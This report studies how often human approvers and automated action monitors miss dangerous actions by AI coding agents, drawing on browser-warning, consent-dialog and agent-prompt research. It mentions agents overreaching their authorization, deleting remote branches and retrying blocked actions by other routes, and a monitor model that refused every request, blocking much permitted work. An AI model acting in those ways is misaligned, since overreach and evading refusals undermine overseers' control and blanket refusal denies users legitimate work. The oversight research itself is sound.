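# How Often Human Approvers Miss Dangerous Actions, and How to Benchmark Automated Monitors Against Them

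## What an approver decides and how the errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run programs and send data over a network. Some of these actions are hard to undo. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, which includes deleting remote git branches, lines of work that a team keeps on a shared server.

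The usual safeguard is to pause the agent before a risky action and show the action to a person, who allows or refuses it. The request is called an approval prompt, and the person is the approver. People who argue that an agent is safe to use often rely on the approver, and they tend to assume that the approver reads carefully. Researchers have measured how people behave in such a position, in older settings like browser warnings and airport screening and, in 2026, at the prompts of coding agents. These measurements matter more now that software makers are giving the approver's job to a second AI system, because whether that improves safety depends on how well people were doing the job.

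### From a command to a decision

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clear out some old build files. The agent writes the shell command `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The folder's name doesn't appear in the command because `$BUILD_DIR` is a variable, a placeholder that an earlier step should have filled in. If that step went wrong, the command can delete the wrong folder.

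*Permission modes*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, describes two ways to handle such a command. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user can approve the action once or allow it from then on. Anthropic warns that an approved command can write anywhere the user's account can. In auto mode, now the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions, a separate model reviews the action instead. This model is an action monitor, an automated system that allows or blocks an agent's actions in the approver's place. By default, it blocks a forced deletion like the one above if nothing in the conversation it sees has assigned the variable, and it lifts the block once the agent writes out the exact path.

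An agent may try again after a refusal. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a blocked agent gets a notice and decides how to continue. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and could no longer tell whether it respected the boundary. A single bad plan can therefore produce several prompts, and it still goes ahead if the approver refuses the first attempt but approves the third.

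The approver often has little information about the action. Most approval prompts in production tools show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like routine installation, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

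### Four outcomes

Either decision-maker, the person or the monitor, can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Refuses the action | Allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| **The action should be stopped** | catch | miss |
| **The action is acceptable** | false block | correct approval |

The two errors have separate rates, each with its own denominator:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{misses}}{\text{misses} + \text{catches}} \qquad \text{false-block rate} = \frac{\text{false blocks}}{\text{false blocks} + \text{correct approvals}}$$

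Among actions that should be stopped, the miss rate is the share that go ahead, and the catch rate is one minus the miss rate. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that the decision-maker refuses. Prevalence, the share of all reviewed actions that should be stopped, determines how many errors of each kind a given pair of rates will produce, but it is not used to calculate either rate.

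The approval rate is the share of all prompts that are approved, whether or not the actions were dangerous. It is easy to collect because the software only has to count clicks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97% for that product's permission prompts. Such a figure doesn't by itself prove that nobody is reading the prompts, though people readily take it that way. Suppose two approvers each see the same 1,000 prompts, 5 of them for dangerous actions, and each refuses 30. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but one could have refused all 5 dangerous actions and the other none.

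| | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions refused | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Acceptable actions refused | 25 of 995 | 29 of 995 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Miss rate | 0% | 80% |
| False-block rate | 2.5% | 2.9% |

A flawless approver would refuse only the 5 dangerous actions, for an approval rate of 99.5%, higher than either of these. Someone who refused 30 prompts at random would also approve 97%, and would on average miss 97% of the dangerous ones. The approval rate can set a minimum for the miss rate, but calculating it requires the number of dangerous actions, which a log of clicks does not contain. If 50 of the 1,000 actions had been dangerous, 30 refusals could have caught at most 30 of them, so the miss rate would have been at least 40%.

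### Who decides what should have been stopped

Every entry in the table assumes a correct answer, but people can disagree about which of an agent's actions are dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is unanimity. The 1,000-prompt example has so few dangerous actions that one disputed label can change a miss rate substantially. If a second judge reclassified as dangerous one action that approver A had allowed, A's miss rate would rise from 0% to 17%.

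Some actions break rules that nobody wrote down. Yang and colleagues ran three coding agents on operations tasks and collected 143 cases of overreach, meaning actions that went beyond what the user had authorized according to the benchmark's reference answers. In 132 of them, the broken rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. For example, one request was to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer allowed deleting only the user's own files, a limit the request had not mentioned. A monitor that approves a broader deletion has made an error by the benchmark's standard, even though it had little basis for refusing. A human approver may judge such cases better, since the approver is often the person who made the request and knows what it meant. Comparisons that give the human and the monitor only the text on the screen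 remove that advantage.

### Sensitivity and threshold

An approver can miss fewer dangerous actions by getting better at telling them from acceptable ones, or by refusing more actions of both kinds. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, measures these two effects separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to evaluate people who oversee AI.

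The theory starts from the idea that each prompt leaves an impression of danger, stronger for some and weaker for others. Dangerous actions give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap: a harmless clean-up can look alarming and a harmful script can look dull. The approver refuses whenever the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula, which in the terms used here is

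$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false-block rate})$$

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. An approver who catches 80% of dangerous actions and refuses 10% of acceptable ones has z-scores of 0.84 and −1.28, and therefore a d′ of 2.12. Zero would mean no ability to tell the groups apart.

An approver can produce very different error rates by moving the threshold, even if their ability to recognize dangerous actions stays the same. The last two columns are for 1,000 prompts, 5 of which are dangerous.

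| Threshold, at d′ = 2.12 | Catch rate | False-block rate | Expected misses | Acceptable actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 42% | 1% | 2.9 | 10 |
| Middling | 80% | 10% | 1.0 | 100 |
| Strict | 95% | 32% | 0.25 | 315 |

A catch rate published without its false-block rate is close to meaningless, because an approver can catch 100% of dangerous actions by setting the threshold to refuse everything. The false-block rate is then also 100%, and the agent does no work. Stanislaw and Todorov note that most researchers record d′ as 0 in such a case, because the answers no longer depend on the actions.

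Something close to this extreme has happened in a real product. Yang and colleagues replayed recorded requests from Claude Code's monitor on a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. The monitor has a quick first stage that passes actions it judges safe and a second stage that reasons about the rest. The stronger model declined to answer all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but false blocks on a set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134. The formula gives a d′ of about 1.48 both before and after. This calculation is rough because the 24 actions and the 224 came from different benchmarks, but it fits what happened, since the first stage did all the sorting and the system as a whole only became stricter.

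*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler shift in AI reviewers, one that catch rates alone would not have revealed. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's criteria. The evidence of any fault was always in view. The experimenters varied how elaborately the recommending assistant described its own checking. Catch rates stayed at 99 to 100% and sensitivity barely changed, but the reviewers wrongly rejected 60% of sound recommendations when the descriptions were most elaborate, up from 39% when there were none. One model's rate of wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96%.

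Human inspectors can drift in the other direction. Quality-control workers often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty changes. Remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors were instead becoming less able to tell faulty items from good ones. A tired approver may likewise still be able to tell a safe command from a dangerous one but need stronger evidence of danger before refusing.

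d′ has limits as a measure of approvers. It assumes that their impressions of dangerous and safe actions follow bell curves with equal spread, which can't be tested with yes-or-no answers alone. It also breaks down at rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. The common correction adds half a count to the catches and the false blocks and one to each total, which gives approver A a d′ of 3.3 and approver B 1.2. With only 5 dangerous actions, A's perfect record becomes a catch rate of 92%, so A's d′ depends heavily on the correction. Finally, d′ assumes that the approver looks at every prompt. An approver who approves four prompts in five without looking and judges the fifth perfectly would catch 20% of dangerous actions, and d′ would wrongly attribute the misses to a mediocre ability to tell dangerous actions from safe ones.

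Where the threshold ought to sit depends on costs and on prevalence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule. If the benefits of correct decisions are left out for simplicity, it reduces to

$$\beta^* = \frac{\text{share of acceptable actions}}{\text{share of dangerous actions}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false block}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

The approver should refuse when the evidence is more than β\* times as likely to come from a dangerous action as from an acceptable one. With 5 dangerous actions in 1,000, the ratio of acceptable to dangerous actions is 199. If a miss is 199 times as bad as a false block, β\* is 1, and the approver should refuse whenever the evidence is more likely to come from a dangerous action than from an acceptable one. If a miss is only 20 times as bad, β\* is about 10.

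Whether strict review is worthwhile depends just as much on how common flawed work is. Chen and colleagues calculated that, with sound and flawed work in equal numbers, the extra rejections in their experiment would be worthwhile only if a missed error did about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 5 in 1,000 pieces of work were flawed, a missed error would have to do nearly 3,000 times as much harm, assuming the same reviewer error rates. Some of what looks like carelessness at approval prompts could be a sensible response to danger being rare, at least where a mistake is easy to repair.

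### Three approvers

Discussions of human approval tend to conflate three kinds of approver. The first is the assumed careful reviewer, who reads and understands every prompt. Anthropic addresses this reviewer when it tells Claude Code users that they are "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists five questions for reviewing any command the user did not write: which files, account or host it touches, whether its target is exact or a broad wildcard, whether it is reversible, whether it could expose a password or key, and whether a read-only command would yield the same information first. At thirty seconds a prompt, reviewing 1,000 prompts would take more than eight hours. For `python3 setup.py`, the reviewer can't answer these questions from what is on the screen.

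Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that such oversight "can fail easily", and they would judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces harm. By that test, we have to measure what a reviewer stops before we can call the oversight effective.

The typical approver is a person measured under ordinary working conditions, with a task to finish and a long run of harmless prompts behind them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, so it doesn't necessarily show growing trust. *Oversight Has a Capacity* contrasts a reviewer who is asked five times and reads each request with one who has reached the three-hundredth routine approval and clicks without reading. That difference is a modeling assumption,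 and measuring its size requires experiments on people.

The attentive approver is also a real person whose performance is measured, but under good conditions. This person is rested, competent to judge the command, informed about what it does, and warned that something may be wrong. They will still miss some dangerous actions, and measurement is needed to find out how many. The assumed careful reviewer's miss rate of zero is an assumption that nobody has checked.

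Whether an action monitor is an improvement depends on which approver it is compared with. A monitor that misses 20% of dangerous actions is worse than the assumed careful reviewer, much better than approver B, and could be better or worse than an attentive approver. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it chose the typical approver for comparison, described as "an average user clicking through prompts". But the same announcement advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which makes sense only if they review those changes more attentively than the average user does.

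## Browser security warnings: how often people click through, and how attention fades

Web browsers put people in the approver's position long before coding agents did. When a browser detects a possible threat on a page, it covers the page with a warning, and the user either leaves or clicks through. A malware warning means the page is on a list of sites that spread harmful software, and a phishing warning means it is on a list of sites that trick visitors into giving away passwords. A certificate warning means the browser could not confirm the site's identity, which can happen because someone is intercepting the connection or because the site's owner forgot to renew a certificate.

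### Twenty-five million warnings

Many security researchers believed, mostly because of laboratory studies, that hardly anyone heeded these warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) checked this belief against ordinary browsing. In May and June 2013, they recorded 25.4 million Chrome and Firefox warnings shown to people who had agreed to share usage reports. The table gives the share that users clicked through.

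| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The Firefox certificate figure is the least reliable of the six because it comes from users of pre-release versions and is based on about 11,000 warnings, compared with 16.7 million for Chrome.

Laboratory rates had been much higher. In a 2009 experiment by Sunshine and colleagues, which Akhawe and Felt review, participants clicked through 55 to 100% of certificate warnings, depending on the browser and site. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, 46% of their participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The same problem affects any experiment on approvers that stages the danger.

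The number of clicks required may not explain why users passed Chrome's certificate warning so often. Passing it took one click, compared with three for Firefox's. But Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks, compared with one for Firefox's, and Chrome users still passed them more often. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on a certificate warning, 84% also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide once and don't reconsider with each further click. Firefox's certificate warning also looked more alarming, with a picture of a policeman, but they doubt that this was the main cause of the difference.

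Part of the gap comes from which warnings were included in each browser's click-through figures. Chrome did not let users past certificate errors on some important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. These blocks made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's, and they removed from Chrome's figures the sites where people were probably most careful. By the paper's estimate, this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

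Firefox also remembered exceptions by default, while Chrome repeated its warning on every visit. Suppose someone turns back at the warning for one site but clicks through to a second site on nine visits. The same behaviour would produce a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox (one of two warnings) and 90% in Chrome (nine of ten). Approval rates for coding agents have this problem too, because once a user allows all future actions of one type, those actions no longer count as approvals.

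Repetition may have worn down Chrome users' attention as well. The most common certificate error, an issuer the browser didn't trust, made up 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and users clicked through it 82% of the time. They clicked through warnings about expired certificates 57% of the time. About half of the click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds for the common error and within 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Fatigue could explain these differences, but so could users recognizing a site that has always shown the same error.

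### Which clicks were mistakes

For malware and phishing, the click-through rate is close to a miss rate, because the lists behind these warnings contained very few false entries and nearly everyone who clicked through was heading for a dangerous page. If each click-through counts as a miss, ordinary users missed between 7% and 23% of the dangers browsers warned them about, far fewer than the stereotype of the oblivious user suggests. The Chrome malware figure is less certain, since it ranged from 11% to 25% from week to week. Chrome warned about a whole page if the page loaded anything from a listed site, such as an advertisement, and visitors to a well-known site may not have believed the warning.

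The 70.2% clickthrough rate for Chrome's certificate warnings is only an approval rate. It can't be read as the rate at which users missed real attacks, because most of the warnings had harmless causes and Akhawe and Felt could not tell which ones. If real attacks were rare, the roughly 5 million warnings that users heeded could have included all of them or none.

Google later redesigned the warning to steer people towards leaving, and the share who left rose from 37% to 62%. This was safer if any of the warnings were real. The redesign lowered people's threshold for leaving, but the two percentages don't show that people had become better at telling an attack from an expired certificate.

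### Herley's case for ignoring warnings

Clicking through warnings may be sensible if nearly all of them are false alarms. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made this argument about security advice in general. Following advice takes everyone a little time every day, while the attack it prevents harms only a few people. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, a precaution that takes everyone more than about one second a day wastes more time than the attack does. Herley put annual phishing losses in the United States at $60 million, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage, that justified less than three minutes of care per person a year, and banks usually refunded the losses anyway. Herley also found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone, and concluded that, to a good approximation,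 "100% of certificate errors are false positives".

The same arithmetic works for approval prompts. Suppose 5 in 1,000 prompts are dangerous, and a reader catches all 5 by spending thirty seconds on each prompt. That is 100 minutes of reading per dangerous action, so the reading saves time only if the damage would take longer than that to fix, on average. It would be worthwhile to prevent the wiping of a production database, but not the deletion of a folder that someone can restore from a backup in ten minutes.

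Herley's evidence shows a flaw in the argument about certificates. Phishing sites almost never presented a faulty certificate, because attackers preferred having no certificate to setting off the warning. Some real alarms were therefore missing because the warning deterred the attackers who would have caused them. Herley accepts that browsers can't drop certificates. The calculation also uses average losses, which suits small, frequent thefts better than rare disasters.

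The theory describes people's behavior in the 2013 data fairly well. Chrome users mostly heeded the warnings that were nearly always right and ignored the ones that were usually wrong. Firefox's 33% clickthrough rate for certificate warnings fits less well, since most of those warnings must also have been false alarms.

*Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a bonus makes people read dialogs more carefully. In the experiment, 1,236 online workers answered a long series of pop-up dialogs, each in front of an inspirational quote. They were told to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted an unknown message. Compared with no bonus, the smaller payment lowered the share of wrong acceptances by 12 percentage points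 and the larger one by 14, so some of the inattention was a choice. But the bonuses did not eliminate it. Answering twenty harmless dialogs beforehand, instead of one, raised wrong acceptances by 16 points. The bonuses were tiny, and an approver with a company's data to lose might respond more strongly.

### Attention over days and weeks

Habituation is the weakening of attention to a repeated signal. Most early research on warnings inferred it from careless clicking. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, looked for it directly with brain scans and, in a separate experiment, by tracking mouse movements. They found that warnings hold attention better when their appearance changes. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, tested twelve such changes on 25 people. The four that worked best were adding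 a symbol, turning the background red, and making the warning jiggle or zoom as it appeared.

Each of those scans covered a single session, and attention might recover overnight. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people at the same hour on five consecutive days (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 2018). Each day the participants saw 40 warnings four times each, for three seconds at a time, and rated their severity. Half of the warnings stayed the same and half varied. An eye tracker counted fixations, the points where the eyes come to rest.

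The average number of fixations per image fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, it fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or roughly 0.8 over the four viewings, and overnight it recovered by about 0.4, around half the loss. By the fifth day, the scans no longer showed significant recovery. Attention to varied warnings fell more slowly but did not recover better overnight.

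*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues) had described the same 15 people a year earlier, so the two papers amount to one scanner experiment. The earlier paper calls habituation "an obligatory neurobiological response, rather than willful carelessness". This claim goes further than the data. People look less at a picture they have already seen, but they may still make the right decision about it.

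The second experiment in the 2018 paper measured decisions. Vance and colleagues built an Android app store and told 102 students that somebody else ran it. Every weekday for three weeks, the students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They had passed a quiz on these four permissions and were warned in the instructions that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many apps that requested them.

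This experiment gives a true miss rate because the researchers knew which apps the students should refuse. The students saw 7,248 permission warnings, just under five per student per day, and 2,695 of these listed a forbidden permission.

| | Miss rate at the start | Miss rate after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning always looked the same | 13% | 45% |
| Warning changed its appearance | 13% | 24% |

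In the paper's statistical model, each additional warning of the fixed kind multiplied the odds of a correct refusal by about 0.97. A typical student's odds fell from 8 to 1 at the start to about 1.2 to 1 after 70 warnings. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusing the next risky app, though this estimate is imprecise and only just significant on a one-sided test. A coding agent can produce 70 prompts in an afternoon, and in the 2026 experiment with 1,053 Claude Code testers, the catch rate fell within a single session.

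Habituation may not be the whole explanation. Students who installed a forbidden app suffered no harm, so they could have learned that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues reply that this was just as true for the group with varied warnings, which kept heeding them much more often. Refusing an app also meant finding another, and three weeks of this may have worn down the students' patience as much as their attention. The analysis covers only the risky apps, so it can't separate students who had stopped noticing the warnings from students who had become more willing to install apps.

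The students' task was in some respects easier than supervising an agent. They had a plainly worded list of four things to look for, and more than a third of the warnings contained one. Dangerous actions are much rarer among an agent's prompts, and research on airport screening shows that rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of targets.

People who have habituated to everyday notifications might also tune out the rare security warning that resembles them, a possibility that Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues examine in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*. If so, making dangerous requests look different from routine ones would help more than varying a prompt's colours, but the software would already have to be able to tell the two kinds of request apart.

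### Forcing people to read

A changed appearance draws attention to the whole dialog. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tried to draw attention to the one field the user should base the decision on. Their designs disabled the risky button until the user waited out a delay, swiped the mouse across the field or retyped its contents.

In the first two experiments, people believed they were being paid to review online games. In the first, a game asked 2,277 people to install a Microsoft plug-in, with the publisher listed as either "Microsoft Corporation" or "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". In the second, a game asked 573 people for access to either a website cookie or all the files on the computer. Each person saw one dialog. Both experiments had harmless and suspicious versions, so the paper's counts show how often people approved a suspicious request and how often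 they refused a harmless one. The counts also give d′ if each group is treated as a single approver.

| Dialog | Suspicious requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, plain | 39% | 37% | 0.1 |
| Installation, retype the publisher | 68% | 40% | 0.7 |
| File access, plain | 49% | 43% | 0.2 |
| File access, highlight and ten-second delay | 81% | 76% | 0.2 |
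| File access, retype the permission | 93% | 77% | 0.7 |

With the plain installation dialog, people refused the fake Microsoft barely more often than the real one. Retyping the name made them better at telling the two apart and added few false blocks. The ten-second delay raised refusals of harmless and suspicious requests alike, so its 81% catch rate reflects people becoming stricter, or losing patience and giving up, rather than getting better at spotting suspicious requests. These numbers are rough, because the groups with modified file-access dialogs had fewer than 40 people each, and some who refused a harmless request may not have wanted the software.

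Reading the publisher's name, the field that revealed the danger, did not always stop people from installing the software. Of the 31 people who retyped the fake publisher's name and installed the software, 23 could later pick out the name they had typed. In pilot tests, people who noticed the misspelling and went ahead anyway often said they trusted their antivirus program.

In the third experiment, which added habituation, 872 people repeatedly clicked "Yes" on a pop-up for two and a half minutes, or for 22 dialogs in some groups. A status field in the pop-up showed only how many they had dismissed. Then the field changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early with full pay. With the plain dialog, 14% pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared. Yellow highlighting barely raised this, to 15%. Designs that blocked the button raised it to between 43% and 73%, and the one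 that required retyping worked best.

Even so, 27% of the retyping group did not press "No" at the first opportunity, although pressing "Yes" required them to copy out the instruction not to press it. A few may have wanted to continue the task, which one participant reported enjoying. The blocking designs may also have had an unfair advantage, because people annoyed by a disabled button had more reason to try the other one.

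The result also bears on Herley's argument. Reading the field would have saved these people time, but they had learned from experience that it held nothing useful. Ignoring it was reasonable until it became a mistake, and they could not have known when that happened without looking.

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied the number of harmless dialogs in a 2014 follow-up, *Revisiting Pop-Up Fatigue and Approaches to Prevent It*. Busse and colleagues later repeated part of that study with the original software. The table shows the share of people who responded to the changed field immediately.

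| Harmless dialogs first | Plain, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

The swipe design performed best in both years, but it resisted habituation less well in 2019. Even after a single harmless dialog, more than half of the people with the plain design missed the change, and in 2019 nearly three quarters did. Habituation increased the number of misses, but most of those in 2019 would have happened without it.

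With practice, the median time to swipe fell from 37 seconds on the first attempt to under 5. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues estimated the lasting delay at 3 to 4 seconds per dialog, or about an hour over 1,000 prompts. For a coding agent, deciding which field to highlight is the harder problem. One line in the installation dialog revealed the fraud, but an approver would learn nothing from retyping `python3 setup.py`.

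## Consent dialogs: app permissions, licence terms and cookie banners

Consent dialogs usually have no answer that is right for everyone, unlike phishing warnings, where the right answer depends on whether the site steals passwords. One person may be happy to let a weather app read their location while another would rather type in a postcode, and both choices are reasonable. A consent decision is an error if the person didn't understand what they were agreeing to, or wouldn't stand by the decision once they saw what it allowed. Refusals can also be errors, for example when someone denies a map the location data it needs to give them directions.

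Researchers have measured whether people look at a request before answering (attention), whether they can say what a yes allows (comprehension), and whether their decision matches what they say they want when a researcher asks about that specific case (agreement with their own preference). Agreement comes closest to a miss rate because researchers can use it to count the requests that went ahead against someone's wishes, but it relies on people knowing their wishes and reporting them honestly.

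### Android's installation screen

In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions once, on the last screen before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online, and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install a coupon app on their own phones while talking through what they were doing. Four of them (17%) looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew the list was there, and ten had never noticed it. With only 24 people, the true share who look could be anywhere from 5% to 37%, but the survey's similar result makes 17% more credible. Three of the ten who knew about the list said they used to read it and had stopped, possibly because of habituation.

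The survey asked each person what three permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 people (3%) got all three right. The marking was harsh, because an answer counted only if the person ticked every correct option and no wrong one. By that standard 21% of the answers were right, but 53% included at least one correct option. For the camera permission, the right answer was to tick all four options, including deleting pictures taken by other apps. The researchers learned only later that any app could delete other apps' pictures.

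Felt and colleagues asked 25 people whether a familiar app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Three of the four people whose app could do this said it couldn't, and 11 of the 21 whose app couldn't thought it could. To rule out an ability, a user had to know which of Android's 134 permissions would have granted it and notice that the permission was missing.

Some people also rejected apps over permissions they didn't understand. Five of the 25 could describe an app they had decided not to install because of its permissions. When tested, one of the five couldn't explain any permission correctly, and another explained two of seven.

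### Licence terms and absurd clauses

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. They planted clauses in its terms of service that an attentive reader would notice, saying that NameDrop would share data with the US National Security Agency and that users would pay by handing over their first-born child. The terms should have taken about 16 minutes to read, but the median student spent 14 seconds on them. Of the students, 93% agreed to the terms and 98% missed the planted clauses.

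These percentages also show that refusing the terms is weak evidence of having noticed the clauses. About 38 students refused but only about 11 noticed the clauses, so most of the refusals must have had some other cause. Scoring the students by refusals alone would have credited several times as many of them with noticing the clauses as actually did.

The same researchers later repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, a group that tends to report strong concern about privacy. In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022), 78% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it, and 83% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". Yet in a separate survey published in 2019, 65% of people over 50 said that they read such policies, which suggests that self-reports are a poor substitute for observing what people do.

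It is harder to say how many of these acceptances were mistakes. The older participants believed they were reviewing a site before its launch and that their accounts could be deleted afterwards. Someone who read the kidney clause could reasonably have assumed nobody would enforce it. The experiments are good evidence that people don't read terms, but weaker evidence that they would accept a serious loss.

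People may learn not to read dialogs from the ones where reading is pointless. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* points out that a software licence offers no real choice, since anyone who wants the software has to accept it. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested whether the habit spreads to dialogs that do offer a choice. They showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, who presumably cared about privacy more than most people. The more a version resembled a licence agreement, the more users accepted it blindly, judging by how fast they answered and whether they opened the help page. Polite wording and button labels that stressed that the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent. The researchers had expected politeness to increase consent, as it does in social psychology experiments. They suspect that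 it did slightly, but that departing from the familiar licence format had a larger effect in the other direction.

### How a banner's layout changes the answer

European law requires websites to ask before they store most cookies, small files that let a site and its advertisers recognize a visitor. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) tested different cookie notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site over four months. The site assigned each visitor one version in rotation, so preferences should have been about the same in every group. The table shows acceptances as a share of all visitors, including those who ignored the notice.

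| Notice | Mobile | Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| "Accept" as the only button, plain | 39% | 21% |
| "Accept" as the only button, highlighted | 51% | 27% |
| List of cookie types or companies, all boxes ticked in advance | about 30% accepted all | about 10% accepted all |
| The same lists, boxes left empty | under 0.1% accepted all | under 0.1% accepted all |

Nearly all the people who accepted everything on the pre-ticked lists did so because of the ticks. Someone who pressed the button without reading would accept everything when the boxes were pre-ticked and refuse everything optional when they were not, so neither choice shows what that person wanted. The result therefore doesn't show that fewer than one visitor in a thousand wanted cookies.

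Visitors were also more likely to respond to the notice in some way when it was in the bottom left corner (37%) than when it was a bar across the top (3%). The corner notice was more likely to cover the text people had come to read. In a follow-up survey, all six people who said they had clicked because the notice was in the way had seen it at the bottom or on the left. A click may therefore show only that the visitor wanted to get rid of the notice.

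Some of the survey's 110 respondents said they had consented because they thought they couldn't use the site otherwise, although the notice blocked nothing. They may have assumed this because of their experience with other sites. Utz and colleagues examined 1,000 notices from popular European websites in 2018 and found that 86% offered no way to refuse, and 57% used highlighting, ticked boxes or similar techniques to steer people towards accepting.

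### Requests that people would have refused

To find out what people would prefer, a researcher has to show them what their consent led to. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week. The phones occasionally took a screenshot when an app used a sensitive permission, such as reading text messages or the phone's location. Afterwards, the researchers showed people these screenshots, told them which data the app had accessed, and asked whether they would have prevented the access.

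Android had allowed all these requests because the user had accepted the permissions at installation. Participants would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests they reviewed, or 35%, and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. They objected to 29% of requests from apps they could see running and 43% of requests from apps in the background. Before the researchers revealed which permission the app had used, participants tried to pick it from five options. For the requests they went on to reject, they were right 24% of the time, when guessing would have given about 20%.

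These preferences are an imperfect standard. Refusing had no consequences in the interview, but on a working phone it might have broken the app. About half of the objections came from a belief that the app didn't need the data, and Wijesekera and colleagues concede that participants may often have been wrong.

Asking about every access was never practical, since apps used the sensitive permissions about 213 times an hour. Android switched to asking the first time an app wants a permission and reusing that answer afterwards. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, estimated how well this rule serves people. About once a day for a month, 131 people received a prompt on their phones asking whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. They said they would have refused 60% of the 4,224 requests, although a refusal again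 had no effect. For the median person, the first answer about an app and a permission matched later answers about the same pair 85% of the time.

This figure combines two groups of participants. Just over half, the paper's "Defaulters", gave the same answer, yes or no, to more than 90% of requests. The rest, the "Contextuals", weighed each request, taking into account whether they could see that the app was running. Reusing the first answer was right 93% of the time for the median Defaulter but only 64% for the median Contextual.

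Agreement with one's own preference also doesn't show whether someone read the dialog, because a person who taps "Deny" every day without reading will agree with themselves almost perfectly. Some Defaulters probably had firm views about privacy and others probably just had a habit, but their answers look the same.

### What a model learns from people's approvals

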